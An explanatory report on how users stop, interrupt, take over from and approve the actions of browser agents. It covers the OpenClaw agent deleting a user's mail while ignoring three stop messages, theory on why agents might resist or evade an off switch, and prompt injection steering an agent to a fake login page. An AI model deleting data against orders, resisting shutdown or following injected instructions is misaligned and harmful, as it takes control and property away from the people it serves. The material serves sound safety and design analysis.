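The evidence for this is Yue's own account and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* counts two orders to stop, although the screenshot shows three. None of these accounts draws on an independent examination of the agent's logs or establishes how much mail she lost. The order of events is fairly well documented, but what caused them is less certain.

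The agent lost its instruction to wait, and it then carried on despite three messages telling it to stop. Yue attributed the lost instruction to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The mistake was understandable, since the instruction had worked well on the test inbox. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, and that the agent afterwards offered to record her rule permanently. That would have helped, but it would still have relied on the model following the rule. Giving the agent permission to read mail but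 not delete it would have been safer.

Judging by OpenClaw's code, Yue's stop messages probably failed because the software didn't recognise them as stop commands. Until that week, it accepted only six words as a stop without a slash ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt"), and the word had to be the entire message. None of Yue's three messages matched, so they would have gone to the model as ordinary chat. Compaction doesn't explain the failure, since Yue sent the messages after the deletions had begun.

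If one of the running commands was a long loop, the model couldn't have read the messages until the loop finished. If her installation held messages until the end of the run, the model wouldn't have read them while it was deleting. It isn't publicly clear which version and settings she used, so both explanations are inferences.

The developers changed the code within days. Version 2026.2.24, dated 25 February (OpenClaw, 2026), accepts many more phrases as stop commands and ignores punctuation at the end. The release notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her messages now work as stop commands, so they probably prompted the change.

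A longer list helps, but it only covers phrases somebody thought of. "Stop, that's the wrong inbox" still isn't on it. If the software reacted to any message containing "stop", it would end the task when the employee wrote "choose the stop near the station". A button avoids this problem as long as it is on the device the user has with her, but Yue was holding her phone and the working control was on another machine.

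The developers also had to restrict who could stop the agent. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) reports that in versions up to 2026.2.26, unauthorised people could send these stop phrases and disrupt someone else's session. Version 2026.3.1 checks whether the sender is authorised. An unwanted stop usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but it can still leave a booking half-finished.

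### InterruptBench

A message that reaches the model in time helps only if the model acts on it correctly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called InterruptBench, which starts from the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a checked selection from the WebArena benchmark. The tasks run on imitation versions of a forum, a coding site, a map, a shop and a shop's management system.

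For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an incomplete or misleading first request and a later message that fixed it. The changes were of three kinds: additions supply a missing detail, revisions correct a wrong one, and retractions remove a condition the user no longer wants. The researchers checked by hand that each message was necessary.

The researchers first let the agent run to the end on the original request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message that changed the request, and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth. By then, the agent had opened tabs, filled in fields and made assumptions.

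The main measure is SR(k), the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of the change:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent needed after the change to complete task i. The bracket is 1 if τ_i is at most k and 0 otherwise. A task the agent never completes counts as 0. SR(10) = 50% means that the agent finished half of the tasks correctly within ten actions of the change.

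With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 50% at k = 10 to 55% at k = 30, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 33% to 38%. All the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so an agent that hadn't adapted after ten actions rarely did so later. Waiting longer is therefore unlikely to help, and a user might do better to stop the task and start again.

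| Model | Additions, success at k = 30 | Extra output tokens per addition | Success after one, two and three mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 138 | 21%, 36%, 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 671 | 15%, 33%, 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 1,699 | 19%, 33%, 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 186 | 12%, 21%, 21% |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 38 | 12%, 19%, 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 89 | 12%, 13%, 14% |

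Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, and providers usually charge by them. An addition raised or lowered the number of actions by less than one on average, but it made the models write more tokens. Haiku wrote 44% more, and Opus only 8% more. Much of the extra text was wasted. In the tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens after receiving it.

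In the comparison runs, Zou and colleagues never sent the agent the message but still judged its work by what the user finally wanted. With revisions, Opus got 4 of the 165 tasks right without the message and 89 with it. With retractions, it got 50 right without the message and 85 with it. Opus did better without the message on retractions than on revisions because an unnecessary condition often doesn't change the answer.

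Messages can also hurt performance. Mistral Large 3 got 21 of the retraction tasks right without a message telling it to drop the condition, but failed 10 of those 21 when it received the message. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model doesn't act exactly the same way every time.

The study has no runs in which the agent received the complete, correct request at the start, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from the change and how much from the task itself. Opus failed 45% of the tasks with an addition, but might have failed many of them anyway.

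In the tests with repeated changes, success rises with the number of messages, but this doesn't show that frequent interruptions help. The first request lacked or misstated several details, and each message supplied one of them, so an agent that had received only one message often couldn't have known the right answer. The rows for two and three changes are more useful for comparing models. Sonnet went from 33% to 41%, while Mistral Large 3 gained almost nothing. Zou and colleagues also describe a slight decline for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the difference is a single task.

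They also varied when the change came and concluded that weaker models' performance drops more when it comes late. Their published figures don't firmly support this, because several rows for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical, and Haiku's result at the 60% mark is 28%, compared with 38% in the main experiment. This looks like a copying error.

In a typical failure from their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when the user said that the journey should start at Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the route and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point, recalculated the route and then answered. In the shuttle booking, an agent could likewise reply "Of course, the 8:30" and then pay for the 8:00 that it had already selected, so the employee should check the page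 rather than rely on the reply.

The study used simulated interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the messages, which may have favored Anthropic's models. They were clear and complete and always arrived between two actions, whereas a real user might type "no, the other one" while a page is loading. The benchmark also contains no instruction to stop or pause, so it can't show whether an agent would have obeyed Yue. All six models date from 2025. Newer ones probably score higher, but there seem to be no published results to show by how much.

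### The off-switch game

A software stop works only if the agent can't get around it. An agent with access to a terminal might be able to restart itself or change the settings that control its stop. In GoClaw, for example, one line in the settings turns off the emergency stop. Researchers have therefore asked when an agent would have a reason of its own to accept being stopped.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) answers this with a simple model. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value u to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If it switches off or the person stops it, the value is 0. The incentive to wait is

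Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

where E means the average over everything the agent considers possible. The first term is the value of waiting for someone who allows every good action and stops every bad one. The second is the value of the better choice the agent could make alone. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action could turn out either way.

Suppose the agent assigns a booking a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A user with perfect judgment would allow the good booking and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore gains 4 by waiting, even though its objective counts only the outcome and includes no rule to obey her.

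The argument holds only if the person is a good enough judge. If she blocks good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as ignoring her, and at higher error rates the agent does better by ignoring her. In general, when a good and a bad outcome matter equally, waiting is better as long as she errs less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself.

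In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the old Magentic-UI interface accepted about 46% of wrong answers but rejected only about 8% of correct ones. In the example, a judge with these unequal error rates would make waiting worth about 3.7, still clearly more than 2. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent which works out what a person wants can do better than one which follows every order, if it has a good model of that person. If the model is poor, obedience is safer.

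Even a person with good judgment may stop an agent wrongly because she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an agent and a person who have different information. In this game, the agent sometimes does best by not letting her decide, even if she is perfectly rational. For instance, the agent may have read on the timetable that the 8:00 shuttle isn't running, while the employee sees only that it has picked a later one and stops it. The agent could often prevent this mistake by explaining its choice first, but not if the user has no time to read the explanation.

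The agent must also be uncertain, and its uncertainty can shrink over time. If it becomes 95% sure that the booking is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5. Waiting is then better only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. An agent that learns a great deal about its user would gradually lose its reason to listen to her, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the problem of fully updated deference. Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent that knows better should be allowed to act, but a user can't easily tell whether the agent knows better or is overconfident.

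Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that an agent's incentive to accept a stop can disappear when developers give it wrong assumptions. Suppose the true probability that an action is good is 0.6, but an overconfident agent believes it is 0.95, and the user errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates a value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. This is a serious objection, because people most need to stop an agent when something in it has gone wrong, and the same fault can remove its reason to accept the stop.

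The game also assumes that the agent's goals match the person's. An agent trained to complete bookings might assign +10 to every completed booking, including those the user regrets. Acting would then score 10, while waiting for a person with perfect judgment would score only 6 on average, because she would stop four bookings in ten. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined ways to give an agent goals that would lead it neither to resist a shutdown nor to try to cause one, and found none that fully worked.

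Finally, waiting has no penalty in the game, and stopping always has the value 0. On a website, somebody else may take the seat while the agent waits. If the delay reduces the value by 1, waiting is worth 5 − 10e and stops being the better choice at e = 0.3. Stopping halfway through a booking can also be worse than 0 if the user is charged but gets no ticket, so the game fits a decision before an action much better than a stop during one.

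Today's browser agents don't work out such averages before each click, so the game doesn't predict their behaviour. It is more useful for showing what a provider would have to get right before relying on an agent's willingness to stop. Those conditions are hard to meet, and an enforced stop that the agent can't interfere with doesn't depend on them.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent might also learn to avoid interruptions during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Suppose it can book through the shuttle company's own site, which earns 10, or through a reseller, which earns 7. The testers have no objection to the company's site, but they interrupt half of the runs there to inspect the payment page, and an interrupted run earns 0. Runs on the company's site therefore earn only 5 on average, so the agent learns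 to use the reseller.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes treating an interruption as something that temporarily overrides the agent's choices, and not as part of the task it is learning. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Whether it does so depends on how it learns, as a comparison of two standard methods shows. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in situation s, and move this estimate towards a target:

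Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation and γ a factor that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually followed. For example, the action might be opening the company's site, with r = 0 and γ = 1. On the next page, paying is worth 10 and the exit forced by the testers is worth 0. Sarsa averages the two, so it values opening the site at 5. Q-learning still values it at 10, so an agent using Q-learning continues to prefer the company's site.

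Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by computing its learning target from the action the agent would have chosen itself, not the one the interruption imposed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) found the expected difference in a small simulated world, where an agent that learned from the actions actually taken made a detour to disable its off switch and a relative of Q-learning did not.

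The proof requires the agent to keep exploring indefinitely. If testers interrupted every visit to the payment page from the start, even Q-learning could never learn the value of paying, so the probability of interruption can rise to certainty only gradually. The result covers what an agent learns from past interruptions, but not an agent that can reason about a future interruption and plan around it.

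Developers usually train language-model agents by reinforcing whole runs that end well, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning in this respect. If a provider trained on real sessions and scored every stopped task as a failure, the agent might learn to avoid whatever makes people press stop. It could make fewer mistakes, but it could also learn to reach the payment step before the user has time to object.

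Leaving stopped sessions out of the training would remove this incentive, but it would also lose information, because people often stop an agent when it has done something wrong. The off-switch game depends on the agent treating a stop as evidence of what the person wants, while safe interruptibility keeps the stop from affecting what the agent learns. A provider could combine the two by finding out why the user stopped the task and scoring only the steps before the stop. The agent should learn from the stop if it chose the wrong date, but not if the employee decided to drive.

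## Taking over the browser and handing it back

A pause leaves the browser unchanged, but after a takeover the agent returns to a page it hasn't seen. Providers mostly use takeovers for logins, payments and CAPTCHAs (tests to tell people from bots). These steps need something the agent lacks or shouldn't have.

### A login from start to finish

Suppose the agent booking the shuttle clicks on the 8:00 departure and the site shows a login page. The model has to recognise the login page from the screenshot or from the page's structure, which usually marks password fields. It also has to judge whether a login is necessary. Many sites offer "Continue as guest" next to "Sign in", and if the agent chooses the guest option, the employee doesn't need to enter a password.

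If she does have to log in, the agent must first stop acting. As with a pause, the software should enforce this, for example by cutting the model's connection to the browser. The software should also stop taking screenshots, because the model may still receive them even when it can't click.

The agent then has to reach her. Mozannar and colleagues gave each task in Magentic-UI a marker that shows whether it needs the user, but this helps only if she is looking at the task list. If she has put her phone away, she needs a notification with the site's address, the reason for the login and the time she has left.

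She opens the live view, checks the address and types her password. The site then sends a six-digit code to her phone as a second factor. She could have stored the password in advance, but the code doesn't exist until she logs in and usually expires within minutes, so she has to be available at that moment.

Once the site accepts the code, it starts a session and shows the seat map. She then returns control to the agent, which in Chrome means clicking "Resume" or "Give back task" in the Gemini chat. An explicit signal like this is better than having the agent resume as soon as the page changes, since she may still have terms to accept or a pop-up to close.

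A user of ChatGPT's cloud browser usually doesn't need the live view to sign in, because what she types in ChatGPT's sign-in form goes directly to the remote browser, according to OpenAI. If the agent gets stuck, it asks her to take over the browser, and she can also request a link to do so.

MacStories tried this in August 2026, a day after OpenAI announced it. On an iPhone, the form appeared for a site with a simple username and password, and the agent then found the data the reviewer wanted. In Safari on a Mac, the feature didn't work. Some sites blocked the login, and sometimes the login panel never appeared. OpenAI may have fixed these faults since, but they show why a product needs another way to log in when the form fails.

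### What providers record during a takeover

A takeover keeps a password private only if no other part of the system records it. The password could appear in a screenshot sent to the model, in the trace, or in a recording of the whole browser that a developer has switched on.

OpenAI's assurances have changed from product to product. For Operator, OpenAI said it did not collect or screenshot what users typed during a takeover. It made a similar statement about screenshots for ChatGPT agent. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI says the model can't see a username or password entered in the sign-in form and ChatGPT doesn't store them. It gives no such assurance for a manual takeover.

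This matters because users end up taking over the browser manually when the form doesn't appear. OpenAI may well have kept its old practice, but a user who types her password into the live view can't confirm that from the documentation.

On services for developers, the company that built the agent may also be able to observe the session. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rents out remote browsers through Browser Run. Developers can switch on a recording that stores the page's structure so that they can replay the session later (Cloudflare, 2026). In its instructions for takeovers, Cloudflare doesn't mention pausing this recording while a person types.

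Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers remote browsers through its AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Session management*, which dates from the service's 2025 preview, AgentCore's optional recordings include network traffic. That traffic includes passwords sent to websites, so a recording could contain them unless AWS or the developer filters them out. The employee can't see the recording or filtering settings when she opens the live view.

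The screenshots also start again at handback. *Nova Act SDK*, the guide to the programming toolkit for AWS's browser agent, Nova Act, warns that sensitive information on the screen will appear in the screenshots when the agent acts. A password field shows only dots, but an agent that reads the page's structure may be able to get the text behind them. The employee should therefore wait to hand back control until the site has accepted the password and loaded the next page.

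That page may still show her home address and past trips, and a private login doesn't keep the rest of the task private. ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them. Some OpenAI staff could view the screenshots, for example to investigate abuse. OpenAI says it handles website information from the cloud browser according to the user's data settings.

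### Payments and CAPTCHAs

Payment details are harder to hide than a password because most sites display the card number as the user types it. If the employee enters it and lets the agent click "Pay", the number will probably be in the agent's next screenshot. She would do better to click "Pay" herself and hand back control on the confirmation page.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over whenever it needed payment details. The cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat before a payment. OpenAI tells users not to paste card details into the conversation and says they may have to complete the final step of a transaction themselves. 9to5Google reported at the launch of Chrome's auto browse that the user presses the buy button.

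None of this helps much if the shuttle site has already saved her card, because the agent can then pay without seeing the number. Hiding the number still prevents the agent from copying it, but only an approval or a spending limit can stop it from using the saved card.

A CAPTCHA contains no secret, so it matters less whether the takeover is private. But the employee usually has to solve it in the agent's browser rather than her own, because the website ties the result to the browser that requested the CAPTCHA. MacStories' reviewer had to solve several on Apple's site for affiliate partners before the agent could continue.

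AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore built-in tools* suggests a live view in which users can take over and solve CAPTCHAs. It first advises developers to avoid CAPTCHAs by using other tools for web searches and keeping the browser for actions on particular pages. This is sensible, because users who had to take over at every search would lose more time than the agent saves them.

Website operators can reasonably object to people taking over to solve CAPTCHAs, because a CAPTCHA is meant to keep bots out and the bot carries on once the person has solved it. An operator probably loses nothing when a real customer does this for a single booking, but it's different when a company employs people to solve CAPTCHAs for hundreds of agents that buy up tickets. Operators can't tell these takeovers apart, so some will block agents even when a person is present. OpenAI leaves this decision to them and advises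 users to open a blocked page in their own browser.

### Cloudflare's structured handoff

Developers who build their own agents need a way for the program and the person to signal each other. Cloudflare demonstrated this in April 2026 with an agent that chose a product on Amazon and asked for help when it had to log in. At that time, the developer had to send the person a link and write code that kept checking the page for signs that the person had finished.

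In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced this with a fixed sequence of requests and replies, which it describes in Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop*. A handoff, in its terms, covers both the takeover and the handback. In the shuttle booking, it would go like this:

| Step | What happens | Cloudflare's command or event |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | The program reaches the login page and starts listening for the completion signal | `Cloudflare.handoffComplete` |
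| Live view | It obtains a link to the tab with the login page and sends it to the employee | `Cloudflare.getLiveView` |
| Request | It asks for "Please log in to the shuttle site" and sets a limit of ten minutes | `Cloudflare.handoff` |
| Takeover | She opens the link, logs in and selects "Done" or "Failed" | None |
| Completion | The program receives the result | `Cloudflare.handoffComplete` |
| Resumption | It continues to the seat map, or deals with the failure | None |

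The program has to start listening for the completion signal before it requests the handoff. Otherwise, it could miss the signal and keep waiting after the handoff has ended. It can also check with Cloudflare whether a handoff is already active, so that it doesn't send the employee two requests for the same login.

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* sets separate time limits for the link and the handoff. The link expires after five minutes by default and after an hour at most. The handoff can last up to 30 minutes if the developer sets a limit, and indefinitely if not. Cloudflare's sample program uses a five-minute link with a ten-minute handoff, so an employee who reads the message after seven minutes would find an expired link while the program was still waiting for her.

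The website has its own limit. If the shuttle company holds a seat for eight minutes, she has to open the link within five minutes and finish within eight, even though the handoff lasts ten. Browserless, another company that rents out browsers, adds in *Hybrid Automation* that a valid link doesn't keep the browser running. A good request would show her the earliest of these deadlines.

If she doesn't respond in time, the completion signal arrives anyway, and the program has to handle the timeout. Cloudflare's sample reports the failure and closes the browser. For a shuttle booking, it would be better to save the chosen departure and ask again later.

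A person can click "Done" without having completed the step correctly. She might have logged in to the wrong account, or thought the next page would load by itself. Cloudflare's older method, which it still documents, handles this better by checking the page. In its GitHub example, the program waits until the page contains the name of a logged-in user. But this method needs something suitable to check for on every website, and the program may resume before the person has finished. A developer can combine the two methods by waiting for "Done" and then checking the page.

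The program stops only because its developer wrote it to wait. Cloudflare doesn't describe any lock that would reject a command sent during the handoff. If the developer makes a mistake, the agent could still click while the employee is typing.

### Nova Act and AgentCore

Nova Act can involve a person in two ways, which AWS calls human approval and UI takeover. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2026) recommends takeovers for CAPTCHAs, passwords and second factors. The agent calls a function written by the developer, which has to find a person, give her control through a live stream and report back when she finishes.

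Developers can build all this themselves or install a ready-made package in their own AWS account. The package alerts people through email or Slack and shows supervisors a list of open requests. AWS advises setting longer time limits for logins than for CAPTCHAs and keeping a full log of every intervention. For a login, the log should record who took over and when, but not what they typed.

AgentCore comes closer to an enforced takeover. Its browser has one connection for the program and another for the live view. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* explains that a developer can disable the program's connection while a person enters login details that the agent shouldn't see, then re-enable it. The model can't click while the connection is disabled.

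According to LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, the command `take_control()` pauses the automation and `release_control()` returns the browser to the agent. The preview documentation for AgentCore's browser gives a time limit of 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most, so a person who responds after half an hour may find the browser gone, along with everything the agent had filled in.

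AWS's *Live View* describes AgentCore's live view as a video stream, so blind users' screen readers can't read the text in it. A separate sign-in form with ordinary text fields would be much easier for them than taking over the browser.

### What the agent can do after the login

These methods can keep the password from the agent, but they also give it the access that the password was meant to protect. When the shuttle site accepts the login, it stores a cookie in the agent's browser. The browser sends this small piece of text with every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the employee. The agent can then book, cancel, change her address or read her past trips.

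The second factor doesn't prevent this, because the site checks it only at login. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the code. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address, so withholding the password still provides some protection there after the handback.

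The agent can use the login cookie without reading it. Websites can mark a cookie so that scripts on the page can't read it, which makes it harder to steal, but the browser still sends it automatically when the agent clicks "Cancel booking". An agent can therefore do a lot of harm just by clicking, although copying the cookie would be worse because a thief could then use the account from another machine.

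The agent's browser also stays logged in after the task ends. If the booking takes six minutes and the site's session lasts 30 days, the agent keeps its access for almost 30 days longer than it needs. In the MacStories test, the reviewer logged in on an iPhone and could then use both accounts through ChatGPT on a Mac.

The most dangerous session is probably the one for the user's email. Other websites send password reset links there, so an agent that can read the inbox may be able to get into accounts the user never gave it access to. It makes sense to be much stricter about an email session than about one with a shuttle company.

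By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks before it visits a new website, so a prompt injection on the shuttle site can't send it to a bank unnoticed unless the employee has already allowed the bank's site. She loses this protection if she selects "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Asking before new sites also doesn't limit what the agent does on a site she has allowed, although OpenAI has it ask separately before consequential actions.

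By default, Nova Act starts each run with a clean browser and deletes the browser's data at the end. Developers can choose to keep the login, for example in a file on their own computer. AWS restricts who can open that file but doesn't encrypt it, and anyone who copies it may be able to use the account. Developers can instead keep the login in encrypted storage on AWS's servers.

In ChatGPT's settings, the user can clear cookies for one site or for all sites. This removes them from the remote browser, but a website may still accept a copy made earlier. Logging out of the site, or using its "sign out of all devices" button if it has one, usually ends the session on the website's side as well.

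### A fake login page

Now suppose the agent clicks on an advertisement for a fake copy of the shuttle site at a slightly different address. The page looks right, so when the agent recognises a login, it asks the employee to take over. An attacker could also lead the agent there by hiding instructions in a review to sign in through a certain link.

Taking over the browser does not protect her here. She types her password into the attacker's page, and although the agent never sees it, as the provider promised, the attacker can immediately enter it on the real site. When that site sends a code to her phone, she types the code into the fake page too, which gives the attacker their own logged-in session.

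She is also in a worse position than if she had found the page herself. People learn not to follow links in unexpected messages, but the agent has followed this one for her, and the request to log in comes from a product she trusts. In a small live view on a phone, she may not look at the address.

OpenAI addresses this with a second model that checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details) before the sign-in form appears. The user can also see the website's address and a preview of its form, and open the live site before continuing. This is better than a takeover without these checks, but if both the model and the user miss the deception, the form delivers the password to the attacker's page. OpenAI doesn't give the model's error rate on its page describing the feature.

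In *Chrome's New AI Can Shop and Log In for You*, Captain (2026) asked what would happen if Chrome's agent, auto browse, tried to log in on a phishing site. Mike Torres, who manages the Chrome product, replied that Google had made auto browse as secure as it could. According to Google, auto browse checks whether a site is legitimate, avoids known malicious sites and uses a model on the user's device to look for scams. It also requires the user to approve each sign-in. Captain still decided against using it for financial accounts or large purchases.

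If the developer knows in advance which sites a task needs, a fixed rule is more reliable. Nova Act lets a developer supply a list of permitted addresses, and its software checks the current address each time the agent has looked at a page. If the list contains only the real shuttle site, the software stops the agent on the copy before the employee gets a request. A general assistant can't easily use such a list, because its users ask for sites that nobody has put on it.

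### Alternatives to typing the password

The user doesn't always have to type the password, and the task doesn't always need her full account. The alternatives protect different things.

| Method | On a fake login page | After a real login |
|---|---|---|
| Manual takeover | Protects the password only if the user notices the address | The agent can use the whole account |
| Sign-in form checked by a second model | Protects the password if the model or the user notices | The agent can use the whole account |
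| Password manager | Normally fills in nothing, because the address doesn't match | The agent can use the whole account |
| Logged-out browsing | The agent has no password to enter | Doesn't apply, as the agent can do only what any visitor can |
| Limited account | The attacker gets only the limited account | The agent can use only the limited account |

A password manager stores each password with the address of the site it belongs to, so it normally won't offer a password on a fake page, however convincing the page looks. This is its main advantage over a person. The protection fails if the user assumes the password manager is broken and copies the password into the page by hand.

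Google says that when Google Password Manager signs in for auto browse, it doesn't share the passwords with Gemini. The user can withdraw permission for these sign-ins at any time. OpenAI says the browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app also supports password managers and can wait while the user signs in.

Developers can do something similar in Nova Act. The model types the username and clicks the password field, separate code enters the password, and the model then clicks "Sign in". AWS tells developers never to put a password or card number in the instructions to the model.

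Yet an example in AWS's user guide for Nova Act does much the same with an access token, a piece of text that opens an account in place of a password. The example inserts the token into the model's instructions and tells the agent to log in with it. If a developer copied this, a prompt injection could cause the model to reveal the token. The token should stay in the software around the model, like the password.

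An agent that browses while logged out needs neither the user's password nor a logged-in session. Until August 2026, the cloud browser could only browse logged out, and OpenAI suggested using it to find flights, check whether a restaurant had a free table or look for an item in a nearby shop. For the shuttle, the agent could find the departures and prices, and the employee could then book it herself in two minutes.

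The drawback is that many tasks people want to delegate require a login. OpenAI's current examples for the cloud browser include comparing plans in a utility account and updating accounting records. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent search while logged out and log in only for the last few steps. That way, the agent reads most of the unfamiliar pages before it has access to anything valuable.

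A limited account is the only one of these methods that restricts the agent after it has logged in. A company could give its agent an account that can book shuttles up to a certain price but can't see other employees' trips. AgentCore has a service that gives agents their own identities, which also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether a person or an agent made a booking.

Private users have fewer options, since most shops and travel sites offer only one kind of account. They can open a second account without a saved card, or pay with a card that has a low limit. OpenAI also recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task. An app connection often has defined permissions, such as reading a calendar without changing it, whereas a logged-in browser has all the user's permissions.

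### What the agent needs to know at handback

When the employee returns the browser, the agent may know nothing about what she did unless she or the software tells it. For the same reason, the Nova Act guide asks developers not to touch the browser while the agent is working: the model "will not know what you've changed".

Suppose she took over only to log in, but then saw that the 8:00 shuttle was full and selected the 8:30. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a new screenshot updates the observation o_t. The goal g and the constraints c stay the same unless she changes them. The internal state h_t may still contain "8:00 selected", which contradicts the page, so the agent might treat her change as an error and switch back to the 8:00.

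The agent should therefore start by checking which tab and page it is on. A login often opens a new tab or replaces the old one, so software that keeps using the original tab may fail even though the login worked. ChatGPT agent had similar trouble resuming after a takeover. It tried to continue from where it had been, but OpenAI warned that it sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user a second time.

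The agent can then compare the page with the last one it saw, which will show that the departure has changed but not why. If the employee chose the 8:30 because the 8:00 was full, the agent should tell her if a seat on the 8:00 becomes free, but she won't need to know that if she chose the 8:30 because of an early phone call. The reason also matters for the return trip and for next week's booking.

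Magentic-UI gives the user control as soon as she intervenes, shows a message that she is in control, and asks her to tell the agent about any changes. Asking her takes little effort and is the most direct way to learn her reasons, but she may forget a change or not realise that it matters. For example, someone who took over to type a password probably won't think to mention that she also closed a pop-up about a different pick-up point.

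The software could record her clicks during the takeover and write the report itself, but this conflicts with the promise not to record what she types. It could instead compare the pages before and after the takeover, leaving out password and payment fields. It would then show her a specific message, such as "You changed the departure from 8:00 to 8:30. Should I use the later time for the return trip as well?" She would only have to confirm or correct it.

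Cloudflare's handoff returns much less information. The program receives only the person's choice of "Done" or "Failed", plus a reason if it failed. The handoff has no standard place to note what changed during a successful takeover, so the developer has to add one.

Finally, the agent has to go through the rest of its plan. In the example, the change of departure affects almost every step.

| Step in the original plan | State after the takeover | What the agent should do |
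|---|---|---|
| Log in | The employee has done it | Skip the step |
| Select the 8:00 | She has selected the 8:30 | Keep her choice |
| Choose a window seat | The 8:30 has its own seat map | Choose again |
| Pay if the fare is $12 or less | The fare may be different | Read the price again |
| Put the 8:00 in her calendar | The time is wrong | Enter the 8:30 |

The calendar entry is the easiest to miss, because nothing on the booking page refers to it. In the InterruptBench tests, agents often failed even when they received a clear message about what had changed, so a change they have to discover themselves is probably harder to handle.

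Some users of Magentic-UI wanted to go back to an earlier step and rerun the task from there. This would help when the agent has misunderstood the handback, since the employee could return to the choice of seat without repeating the login. Software can quite easily restore the agent's plan and memory to that point, but it can't restore the website, which may still be holding the first seat or have already charged her card.

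The agent can safely repeat steps that only read information, such as a search for departures. Before it repeats any other step, it must check for an earlier booking or charge, as it does after a pause. If the employee asks it to start again from the seat map after she has paid, it should look for an option to change the existing booking, or she will end up with two bookings.

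## Asking for approval before consequential actions

After the employee has logged in and handed back the browser, the agent can pay for the shuttle with her saved card without further help. Requiring her approval gives her another chance to prevent a mistake. The agent prepares the payment, and the software holds the click on "Pay" until she approves or rejects it. This is less work for her than a takeover because the agent still does the clicking. But it protects her only if the software requests approval before consequential actions and she reads the requests.

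### What a yes covers

The employee allows a single action when she approves a request, and answering the agent's questions doesn't authorize anything. She can also give permission in advance for a website or for a kind of action, such as typing into forms. That permission covers actions she hasn't seen, possibly including bookings the agent makes next month. She gets far fewer requests this way, so advance permission is a good choice where she could accept the worst thing the agent might do.

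A request for approval should include any detail that might change the user's answer. "Continue with the booking?" could refer to any departure at any price, whereas "Pay $12 for the 8:30 on Friday" lets the user notice a wrong day. The software should read the price and web address from the browser, because an agent that has misread the price will repeat the mistake in its request. If the fare rises to $15 while the user is deciding, a yes to the old price should not count, and the software should ask again.

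### Which actions are irreversible

Products usually ask before actions that the user can't undo, but many actions on websites are only partly reversible.

Adding an item to a shopping cart is nearly harmless because the user can remove it. Six of the twelve participants in Magentic-UI's user study thought an agent could do this without approval. On a booking site, however, the same action may put a seat on hold.

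Sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it. Some mail services wait a few seconds before sending so that the user can cancel, but this helps only if she is watching. A draft can still be changed or deleted, so the agent can write the whole message without asking and request approval just before sending it.

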